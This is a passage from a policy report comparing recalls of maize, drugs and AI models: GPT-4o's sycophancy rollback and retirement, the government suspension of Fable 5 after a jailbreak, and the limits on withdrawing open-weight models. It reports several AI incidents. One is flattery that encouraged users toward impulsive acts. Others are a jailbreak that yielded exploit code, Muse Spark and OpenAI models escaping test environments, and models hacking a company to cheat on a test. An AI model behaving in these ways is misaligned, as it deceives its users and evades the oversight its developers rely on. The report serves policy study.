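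Contaminated seed was a longer-lasting problem than contaminated grain, because planting it would produce another contaminated crop. In October 2000 Aventis gave up its licence, which made it illegal to sell StarLink seed, and began destroying its remaining stock. USDA then bought other companies' seed in which tests had found Cry9C. It had expected to pay $15 million to $20 million (USDA 2001), and had spent nearly $13 million when Just Food published *US agriculture department spends millions on GM seed*. By June 2001 the department had bought and destroyed 332,000 bags from 63 companies, according to *StarLink's Impacts on the Farm Economy*, by the advocacy group IATP. A bag sows two to three acres, so this was enough seed for 660,000 to 1 million acres, or two to three times the area planted with StarLink in 2000. Most of the plants would not have carried the gene, but planting the seed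 would have spread it to many more farms.

### What the recall cost

Aventis expected to spend between $100 million and $1 billion on the clean-up. WRAL TechWire (2016) reported that the company's former chief operating officer later said the clean-up had cost several hundred million dollars. Farmers who had not grown StarLink won a $110 million settlement, and consumers who blamed the maize for allergic reactions won $9 million.

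Carter and Smith estimate that the contamination lowered American maize prices by about 7% for at least a year. On annual farm revenue of roughly $17 billion, that would be about $1.2 billion. *Two Approaches to Measuring the Economic Impact of StarLink Corn* (Schmitz, Schmitz and Moss, 2004) gives a much lower estimate of $25 million to $290 million. It uses different methods and subtracts the government payments that farmers received when prices fell below a set level. Taxpayers covered that part of the loss. People who bought maize for feed gained from the lower price, so the total cost to society was smaller than the fall in prices suggests.

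Nearly all of this expense came from retrieving grain and from fear of contamination. Stopping seed sales cost little by comparison because farmers could plant other maize. A withdrawal before the 1999 harvest would have avoided most of the cost.

### Whether StarLink made anyone ill

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) investigated people who had reported illness after eating maize products and concluded that 28 of them had apparently had allergic reactions, according to its *Executive Summary*. An FDA laboratory then tested their blood for antibodies to Cry9C, comparing it with blood stored from before StarLink entered the food supply and with blood from people with other severe allergies. None of the samples showed a response consistent with an allergy to Cry9C.

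This makes it unlikely that StarLink caused those reactions, but CDC's *Summary and Recommendations* does not rule it out completely. People can have food allergies without detectable levels of the antibodies the laboratory measured. The laboratory also had no blood from anyone known to be allergic to Cry9C, so it could not confirm that its test would detect the allergy. EPA's outside scientific advisers thought the protein had a medium likelihood of being a potential allergen, but a low probability of causing allergies in the amounts found in food. Between 2001 and 2007 nobody reliably linked an allergic reaction to the protein.

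The recall may therefore have prevented no illness, like the withdrawal of the morning sickness drug Bendectin. But it was easier to defend at the time of the decision, because people could eat taco shells made from other maize, while Bendectin's users lost a treatment that worked. With so little benefit at stake, even a small probability of serious allergies could justify ending sales. It is less clear that the same probability justified spending several hundred million dollars to remove the last traces of StarLink.

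### How the traces disappeared

StarLink turned up in fewer and fewer tests after 2000. The Japanese figures below come from Carter and Smith, and the American ones from EPA.

| Period | What was tested | Share positive |
|---|---|---|
| April to September 2000 | Feed maize bound for Japan | 67% |
| October 2000 to March 2001 | Feed maize bound for Japan | 47% |
| April to September 2001 | Feed maize bound for Japan | 15% |
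| April and August 2001 | Grain in the United States | about 9.5% |
| September 2004 to August 2005 | Grain in the United States | 0.04% |
| October 2005 to September 2006 | Grain in the United States | 0.01% |

The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, but both fell steeply. The American figures come from a programme of more than 4 million tests at over 400 facilities. A food cargo for Japan still tested positive for StarLink in December 2002, more than two years after sales ended. The last verified positive at an American mill was in 2003, according to the University of Hawaii's agriculture college.

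Some of the later positives were probably false. When a government laboratory retested 56 samples that had tested positive in the field, 42 were negative on the same kind of test. A more sensitive method gave positive results for 16 of 155 kernels from maize bred in the 1970s and early 1980s, before StarLink existed. A second laboratory could not reproduce those results in other kernels from the same seed lots. Once a product becomes this rare, false positives can outnumber true ones, and the number of positives may never reach zero.

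EPA estimated that the most exposed people ate up to 57 micrograms of Cry9C a day in 2000 and 0.007 micrograms in 2006, a roughly 8,000-fold reduction. The true reduction was probably smaller, because the first figure was a deliberately high estimate made when little data existed. EPA concluded that further testing would not make food safer, and the FDA withdrew its advice to test on 25 April 2008, the day EPA (2008) announced the final report.

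### Why a crop that could copy itself faded

Whether a self-copying product spreads or fades depends on R, the average number of new copies that each existing copy leaves a year later. An R above 1 means the product spreads even when nobody sells it, while an R below 1 means it dwindles even when nobody collects it. The share of American tests that were positive for StarLink fell about 950-fold in roughly five years, which corresponds to an R of about 0.25. This estimate is rough because a load counts as positive whether it contains one StarLink kernel or thousands.

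R was low mainly because American farmers buy new maize seed every year. Commercial maize is a hybrid of two parent lines, and its offspring yield less, so farmers have little reason to save grain for planting. A StarLink kernel that went to a mill or a feedlot produced no new plants. The gene could persist mainly through contaminated seed, which companies could test and destroy, or spilled kernels that sprouted the next spring. The National Corn Growers Association advised farmers to plant soybeans or oats on former StarLink fields, where stray maize plants are easy to spot and kill. Maize also rarely survives for long outside cultivated fields.

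Testing by buyers strengthened this check, because farmers and seed companies that ignored the problem risked having their product rejected. By 2006, however, removing the loads that tested positive reduced the highest estimated exposure by only about 2.5%. New harvests had replaced the old grain by then, and this replacement was keeping StarLink out of the supply more than the recall was.

Replacing a product with a newer one can substitute for a recall when people use up the old product quickly and the new one does not share its hazard. This works slowly for cars, and more slowly still for PCBs, which can outlast the transformers that contain them. It helps less with AI model files, which do not wear out and which people can copy exactly.

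An incomplete recall also has a more lasting effect on a product that only persists than on one that reproduces. Burned PCBs are gone for good, so destroying half the stock removes roughly half the future leakage. But a population that doubles every year recovers in less than seven years from a recall that destroys 99% of it. For such a product, permanence, s, is close to zero unless someone finds the last breeding survivors or brings R below 1.

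Many living products lack the checks that stopped StarLink. Creeping bentgrass is a perennial that spreads by wind-blown pollen, tiny seeds and runners. A herbicide-resistant version developed for golf courses escaped from trial fields in Oregon in the early 2000s and was still growing wild there more than a decade later, although it had never gone on sale. Cane toads, which Australian officials released in 1935 to eat beetles in sugar cane, have bred and spread across the north of the country. The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened viruses that can pass between children and, where few people are immune, regain the ability to paralyse. Countries withdrew the type 2 part from routine use in 2016, but outbreaks of viruses descended from it continued, and health workers have had to fight them with more live type 2 vaccine.

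## Switching off a hosted AI model: GPT-4o, Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The provider of a hosted AI model can recall it without first having to find the copies, as people had to do with maize and PCBs, because every copy runs on the provider's own computers or on those of cloud companies it works with. Switching the model off ends supply and use together, so a withdrawal is also a recall. Two American companies have done this with widely used models, OpenAI with GPT-4o and Anthropic with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

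### An update that flattered users

GPT-4o was the standard model in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, from May 2024 to August 2025, and OpenAI changed it several times by training it further. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

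In this kind of training, the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and the model becomes more likely to give highly rated answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. This signal and other changes had each looked beneficial, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

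None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company also tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. That trial could hardly have exposed the problem, because it relied on the same kind of approval that had skewed the training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and released the update.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

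OpenAI had released five major updates in about 50 weeks, so without the rollback the flawed version might have stayed in use for about ten weeks. If the harm was spread evenly over that time, about 95% of it was still preventable when the rollback began. Removing the flawed version had almost no downside, since users went back to the model they had used the week before.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the measurable results look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. The company had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, but said it would announce even subtle changes from then on.

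### Retiring GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI gave no notice period and that old conversations opened in the new model. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back, and by 12 August all paying users could choose it again.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from those days. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One user called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026, of which 22,879 gave a reason for keeping the model. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship,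 and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent replacement.

These percentages describe campaigners, since everyone in both samples had used a hashtag that calls for keeping the model. The posts in Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts. When OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Out of 500 million users, that is half a million people. The percentage probably understates demand, because the company had brought the model back only for paying users.

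Altman had promised plenty of notice before any future removal. OpenAI announced the removal on 29 January 2026 and took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. Business customers could keep using it in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help pages. Developers can still reach two versions from 2024 through the API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model. OpenAI plans to shut those down on 14 January 2027, 17 months after it first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. But the newer one dates from November 2024, and Wu points out that OpenAI never offered a permanent copy of the later version that ChatGPT users knew.

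The distress of users who lose a model belongs in k, the cost of removal, even if the model caused their dependence. VentureBeat reported one critic's argument that the campaign to keep GPT-4o was itself a sign of danger, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. The protests alone can't show whether he is right, since people also campaign for products that are simply useful. OpenAI had presented less emotional reliance as an advantage of GPT-5. Then, in response to users who missed GPT-4o, it worked on the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and let people adjust how warm the models were. If GPT-4o's warmth was part of the danger, retiring it may not have been a permanent fix, because some of that warmth may have come back in the replacements.

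A provider can also take a model out of use for some conversations only. According to Wu, OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. Users then lose their chosen model only in conversations where the provider sees a risk, whereas a carmaker can't disable a faulty car just for the journeys where the fault matters. Some users complained that the switching made GPT-4o unreliable.

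### Four days in June 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for defending their own systems. Fable 5 was for the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and blocked what looked like requests for help with a cyberattack.

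Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past some of these safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Other companies called officials too.

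Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a company source says the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. An official says in the same article that the administration had already spent hours that day asking the company to withdraw the latest model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* reports that the administration tried for about 24 hours to get a voluntary withdrawal.

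The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even if nothing crosses a border. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and kept its other models running. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

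On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of more than 100 trusted American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Foreign employees of these partners and of Anthropic were also allowed to use it, according to Tech Policy Press. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

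| Event | Time in use before the decision | Time to take effect | What users had instead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | 4 days | about 24 hours | the previous version | permanent |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | 15 months | at once, as accounts received GPT-5 | GPT-5 | reversed within 5 days for paying users |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | 3 days | under 5 hours | older Claude models | reversed after 19 days |

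No physical recall has matched the speed and reach of Anthropic's shutdown. It brought c, the share of the product withdrawn, to nearly 1 in an evening, whereas the Takata recalls left millions of inflators in cars after more than a decade. If people would otherwise have used Fable 5 for at least six months, 98% of any harm still lay ahead, so p was also close to 1.

### What Anthropic agreed to

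Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the controls because Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, as Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports from the Financial Times. The specific commitments appear in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

- **Testing before release.** Government testers will get earlier access to models that are a significant advance in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
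- **Reporting.** Anthropic will tell officials promptly about significant new ways around its safeguards, and share the fixes so that they can test them.
- **Research.** Anthropic will set up teams for joint security work with the government and provide computing power for it.
- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard for the most advanced models.

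Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so some of the disruption from the recall continued after the model came back. Some users complained of worse performance and of blocked answers to basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

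Anthropic and other companies are drafting a scale for grading such bypasses, known as jailbreaks. The draft grades a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how easily others could find it. An agreed scale would have given the two sides more definite criteria to argue over on 12 June.

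### Whether the order was justified

Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. In its tests, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

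If those tests are right, the suspension did little to stop anyone from using the reported technique, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. In the formula, s was close to zero for that danger.

Officials saw a broader risk. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the model, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). A source close to the government told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. According to Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, partly because of worries about which foreign companies could use Mythos. The jailbreak may therefore have prompted the order without being its only cause.

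A model can have dangerous skills even if a particular jailbreak unlocks only harmless ones, so Anthropic's defence does not contradict its advertising of how dangerous the model was, though the law firm Mishcon de Reya considers the combination awkward. The finding did show that the safeguards had gaps, and Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks much more.

The test for doubtful drugs, whether q × H is greater than B, is useful here too. If officials put q, the probability that the danger was real, at 1%, the withdrawal passes only if H, the damage from the attacks it prevented, was more than 100 times B, what users lost in nearly three weeks without the models. H includes only damage that attackers could not have done with other models. Officials might reasonably have feared that much damage from a model with exceptional hacking skills, but they have not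 published an assessment that others could check.

Onakpoya and colleagues likewise recommend suspending suspect drugs while investigators look into the danger, and the suspension of the AI model ended fairly quickly. A narrower measure might have worked just as well. Anthropic could perhaps have blocked nearly all cybersecurity requests while it trained the new classifier, leaving most other work untouched. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could get around. Many specialists think no AI company can provide such safeguards, in which case a recall that required them would never end.

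The legal basis was doubtful too. According to Just Security, Commerce used a kind of private letter that it regularly sends to chip exporters about sales to China. Kessler said that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not require review by other departments. This letter relied on rules about foreign military intelligence that name particular countries. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called using them to require a licence for every foreigner in the world "without precedent". An essay in the Harvard Law Review questions whether letting someone use a hosted model counts as an export at all.

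Drug regulators often waited years for better evidence, but a hosted model may be withdrawn too hastily, because an official can end its use in an evening while customers and the provider bear the losses. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a process would slow the decision somewhat, but a delay of a few days would reduce p only slightly when the model has months of use ahead.

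### What customers lost

Legion, a Californian legal software company that employs Canadians working from Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court to cancel the order. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes Legion's complaint that it "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously". Legion called the harm irreparable because competitors could move ahead while it waited.

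A company seeking an injunction has good reason to describe its losses in those terms. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, too short for most customers to rebuild their work around it, and Legion could still use Anthropic's older models. A customer's actual loss was the difference between Fable 5 and the best available substitute. That difference was probably modest for many customers, but it could be large for a company that had just moved its development to the new model.

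Some customers may have depended on Fable 5 without choosing it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that software can be set to use a provider's latest model automatically. The law firm advised companies to search their internal tools, automated agents and code for requests to the suspended models, and to disable or reroute those requests. Switching to Opus 4.8 could require new checks, for example where a contract or regulator specifies how a company must validate its software.

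Advance notice would reduce this disruption, but safety recalls can seldom wait. OpenAI promises developers at least six months before it retires a generally available model, "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". Customers therefore have the least time to prepare when the danger is greatest. Those who cannot tolerate an interruption need to test a second model beforehand, preferably from another provider, since a government order or a security breach could affect several models from the same company. The suspension also gave some customers and governments a stronger reason to favour open-weight models, which no provider can switch off.

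### What remains after the switch-off

Turning off a model stops new answers but doesn't undo the effects of earlier ones. Rolling back the sycophantic GPT-4o, for example, did not reverse what users had already done with its encouragement, such as sending an angry message or leaving a job. In the formula, this harm falls outside p, as do the injuries of people who took thalidomide before its withdrawal.

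Code written by a model also remains after the model is switched off. A program that Fable 5 wrote on 10 June can run without the model, so any security flaw in it remained after 12 June. Similarly, if an attacker had used the model to discover a weakness in a bank's software, the attacker would still know about it, and only a repair by the bank would help. Defenders also still know about the weaknesses they found and keep the repairs they made.

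Providers could follow up some of this harm if they keep records. Anthropic required itself to keep Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. Such records link an answer to the account that received it, much as a car's registration links the car to its owner. A provider that discovered its model had been writing a particular flaw into programs could search the records and warn the affected customers. But it would have to do so within the 30 days, and storing the conversations reduces customers' privacy.

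### Distillation

A hosted model's abilities can also survive in other models. In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to answer similarly. The second model has its own weights, stored on the developer's computers, so the first model's provider cannot disable it. StarLink's gene spread in a comparable way when pollen carried it into a neighbour's maize, which the original seller did not control.

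The copy is usually incomplete. It learns mainly what the questions covered, so the original model's safeguards, which block dangerous answers, also keep those answers out of the copy's training. General skills such as programming can still transfer, and the copy may have weaker safeguards or none. It could also pick up faults, and would probably learn to flatter if it were trained on thousands of flattering answers.

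Distillation does not take much time. If 10,000 accounts each sent 200 requests a day, they would collect 6 million answers in three days, which is how long Fable 5 was available before its suspension.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is indeed common and is not in itself illegal, and developers often distil their own large models into cheaper ones. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

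It is uncertain how much of a model's ability passes to other models through distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Either way, s for a hosted model falls the longer the model is available, because others have more time to collect its answers. If Commerce had waited 15 months to suspend Fable 5, the shutdown would have been just as fast, but other companies might by then have been running models with many of the same skills.

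## Trying to take back an open-weight AI model

In April 2024 researchers at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, a language model whose weights anyone could download, and deleted it a few hours later. In an apology on 16 April, quoted in Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024), the team said it had not released a model for months, was unfamiliar with the new release process and had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required check of how readily a model produces abusive or hateful text.

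By then several people had downloaded the files and re-uploaded them to GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The WizardLM channel on the chat service Discord also appeared to link to a list of copies. Microsoft had published the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives everyone irrevocable permission to copy and redistribute it, so it had little legal basis for demanding the copies back.

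In this report's terms, Microsoft attempted a withdrawal. It stopped supplying the model but had no way to recall the copies on other people's computers. The withdrawal also failed, because some of those people made and distributed new copies, whereas the owner of a faulty car can only resell that one car.

This recall started about as early as a recall can. Almost all of the model's use lay ahead, so p was close to 1. But c was close to zero for people who had already downloaded the model, and anyone else could get it from them. The failure may have done little harm, since the team had skipped the test rather than failed it, and nobody showed that WizardLM-2 was dangerous. But a developer that discovered a serious danger a few hours after publication would be just as unable to take the model back.

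A later removal involved many more files. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) counted 8,164 repackaged copies of models with altered safeguards on Hugging Face. One account that had posted about 11% of them has since disappeared from the site, and it is unclear whether Hugging Face or the owner removed it. The account had repackaged models that other people had published, so its disappearance did not remove the originals. Nobody seems to have traced what happened to each model, but the account's removal does not affect copies under other accounts or on other sites.

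### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what the developer of a hosted model can still do after release: monitor use, limit it, investigate abuse, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these to a copy someone has downloaded.

| Task | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
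|---|---|---|
| Revoke access | The provider closes the account | The user needs no account |
| Monitor use | The provider can keep and search records | Only the user can keep records |
| Correct a fault | One update reaches everyone | Each user decides whether to install it |
| Retire the model | The provider switches it off | It runs for as long as someone keeps it |

A developer that cannot see how people use its model learns of harm later, if at all, and p falls before any recall begins.

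During cybersecurity testing, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because of a setup error by the testing company. The model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, 27 days after opening the model to the public (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). Because Meta hosted the model, it could still change it for everyone. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. If a similar fault came to light 27 days after that release, Meta could publish a corrected model but could not make anyone switch to it.

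Other companies build published models into their products and inherit any flaws, so they must apply any correction too. People also alter models and publish the results. As Toh and Jain point out, a safety test of the original reveals little about an altered version, and nobody has to test that version before others start using it.

Licences are a weak substitute for control over a model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button" and reports that Meta's models allegedly ended up in Chinese military work, although Meta's licence prohibited military use.

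The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), draws on advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and also concludes that nobody can roll back all existing copies of a published model. Bengio and colleagues still consider removal from hosting sites a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. Someone with a passing interest in misusing a model may give up when the usual download page is gone, but a motivated person will look for a copy elsewhere and probably intends to do more with it. The cases that a removal misses are therefore likely to be worse than average, as with the last unrepaired Takata cars.

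A hosted model can become just as hard to recall if someone steals its weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

### The European Union's power to recall a model

The EU's power to recall general-purpose AI models extends to open-weight ones. *Article 93* of the AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

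The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). They postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems, but the official text shows no change to Article 93, and enforcement of that article began on schedule.

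*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted on 20 July, also lets it order urgent interim measures, such as stopping a provider from making a model available, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs only a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act, together with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

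Even if the Commission had had all these powers in April 2024 and had ordered Microsoft to recall WizardLM-2, Microsoft could not have disabled the copies on other people's computers. It had already deleted its own files within hours. It could also have removed the new uploads from GitHub, which it owns, asked Hugging Face to do the same, and warned any companies it knew were using the model.

Article 93 applies to the model's provider and does not mention the hosting sites, cloud companies or private individuals who may have the other copies. It does not provide for takedown orders like those EU authorities can send to online marketplaces, although other laws might let them act against the hosts of an AI model. The Act's definition of making a model available, as quoted in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, covers supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether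 or not anyone pays. Giving a model away therefore does not exempt a company from the rules, but a hobbyist who re-uploads one probably falls outside them.

It is also unclear what recalling a model would legally require, because the Act defines recall only for AI systems. A court would probably hesitate to uphold a fine against a company for failing to retrieve copies it cannot find.

An order would still end the provider's own supply and any hosted version it runs. Law-abiding businesses would have a strong reason to stop using the model, and large hosts might remove it to protect their reputations. The threat of an order may also make developers more careful before they publish. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models already focuses on safeguards before release because, as Özcan and colleagues explain, developers have such difficulty monitoring open-weight models afterwards.

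The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, prefers to begin with a "technical compliance dialogue" with the provider. That is sensible for a hosted model, which the provider can switch off when the talks end. For open weights, even a week of talks is long, since copies of WizardLM-2 spread within a few hours. The office may also lack the staff to act quickly. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain that judged the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

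### How much of a recall is still possible

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks people exaggerate how hard it is to ban an open-weight model. He argues that users get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face, or run the model on servers owned by companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that an American ban can cover all of these. Some people would evade it, as some evade gun bans, but he considers gun bans a great benefit to public safety.

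Usage figures partly support him. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for its customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, every day. That is twice the volume that OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. A government with authority over Fireworks could stop all of this use with one order, much as the Commerce Department stopped the use of Fable 5.

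But someone who already has the files and a suitable computer needs neither a download site nor a cloud company, so MacCarthy goes too far when he writes that bad actors would have to rely on such services. He quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who expects a ban to stop only legitimate American companies and researchers while bad actors abroad download the model. MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach offshore facilities, and proposes cooperation with China to close that gap.

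How well an order to hosts works depends on who causes the harm. Suppose that hosts who obey the order account for 80% of a model's use, and the rest is on private copies. If harm is spread evenly over all use, c is 0.8, which is higher than for most car recalls. If the people with private copies cause 90% of the harm, c is only 0.1. The higher figure is more realistic for a fault that hurts ordinary users, such as a tendency to flatter them or write insecure code, and the lower one for deliberate misuse.

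Hosts would also have to recognise altered versions of a banned model. More than 230 technology companies and organisations defended open models in a July letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), but they conceded that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace.

Expensive hardware also limits who can run a large model. The memory needed for a model's weights is roughly the number of weights times the bits used for each, divided by eight to give bytes. At four bits each, a trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes, so the model needs at least seven data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few people own such a machine, and those who rent one depend on a cloud company that could refuse them.

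This protects mainly against amateurs. If each chip costs $3 an hour to rent, renting seven costs $21 an hour, which is no obstacle for a criminal group. A cloud company also cannot easily tell what a customer is running. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 4 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop. Developers keep getting more ability out of small models, so an ability that needs a data centre this year may soon run without one.

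Old models also fall out of use when better ones appear, much as new harvests displaced StarLink maize. If a model's use halves every six months, three quarters of its total use comes in the first year. This decline limits the total harm from an irreversible release, but it doesn't prevent the harm in that first year. The replacement may share the hazard, since a model that is better at programming is usually better at attacking software. Someone who values an old model because it lacks a safeguard can keep the file indefinitely.

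Some dangers fade on their own. For example, an old model is of little use to an attacker if it can find only software flaws that companies have since repaired. But instructions for making a poison do not go out of date in the same way.

Perhaps the best reason to worry less about a release is that it may add little to the tools people already have. Researchers call the risk it adds its marginal risk. If people can already download an equally capable model, publishing another does little damage, and recalling it would do little good. Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable 5 in June.

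Bengio and colleagues take marginal risk seriously as a test, but warn that it is hard to estimate and that small additions accumulate. If ten successive releases each raise the overall risk by 5%, the total increase is 63%, even though no single release looked important. A hosted model with the same ability is a poor baseline for measuring marginal risk, because its provider can monitor it, improve its safeguards or switch it off. Publishing an open-weight equivalent makes the ability permanent, which adds risk even if the two models get identical test scores.

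### Models that nobody can take away

Many users choose open-weight models because nobody can suspend them the way Anthropic suspended Fable 5. The signatories of the industry letter argue that organisations want assurance that they will not be locked into one provider or lose what they have built.

In July 2026 Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate an attack on its own systems. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the providers could not tell an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware, where no provider could refuse the request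 or withdraw the model halfway through. The model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, rather than the days Hugging Face would usually have expected, and no sensitive data left the company.

Permanence also makes research repeatable. Scientists can repeat an experiment on a hosted model only while its provider keeps the same version running, but another laboratory can repeat it on the same downloaded weights ten years later. Toh and Jain oppose publishing the most capable models, but they count reproducible research and independent auditing among the benefits of open weights. Bengio and colleagues add that people can adapt open models to languages with few resources, and that more researchers can look for flaws.

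A provider could also offer these research benefits without publishing the weights, by storing its old versions and giving approved researchers access to them. The researchers would then depend on the provider's goodwill and on any government that can give the provider orders.

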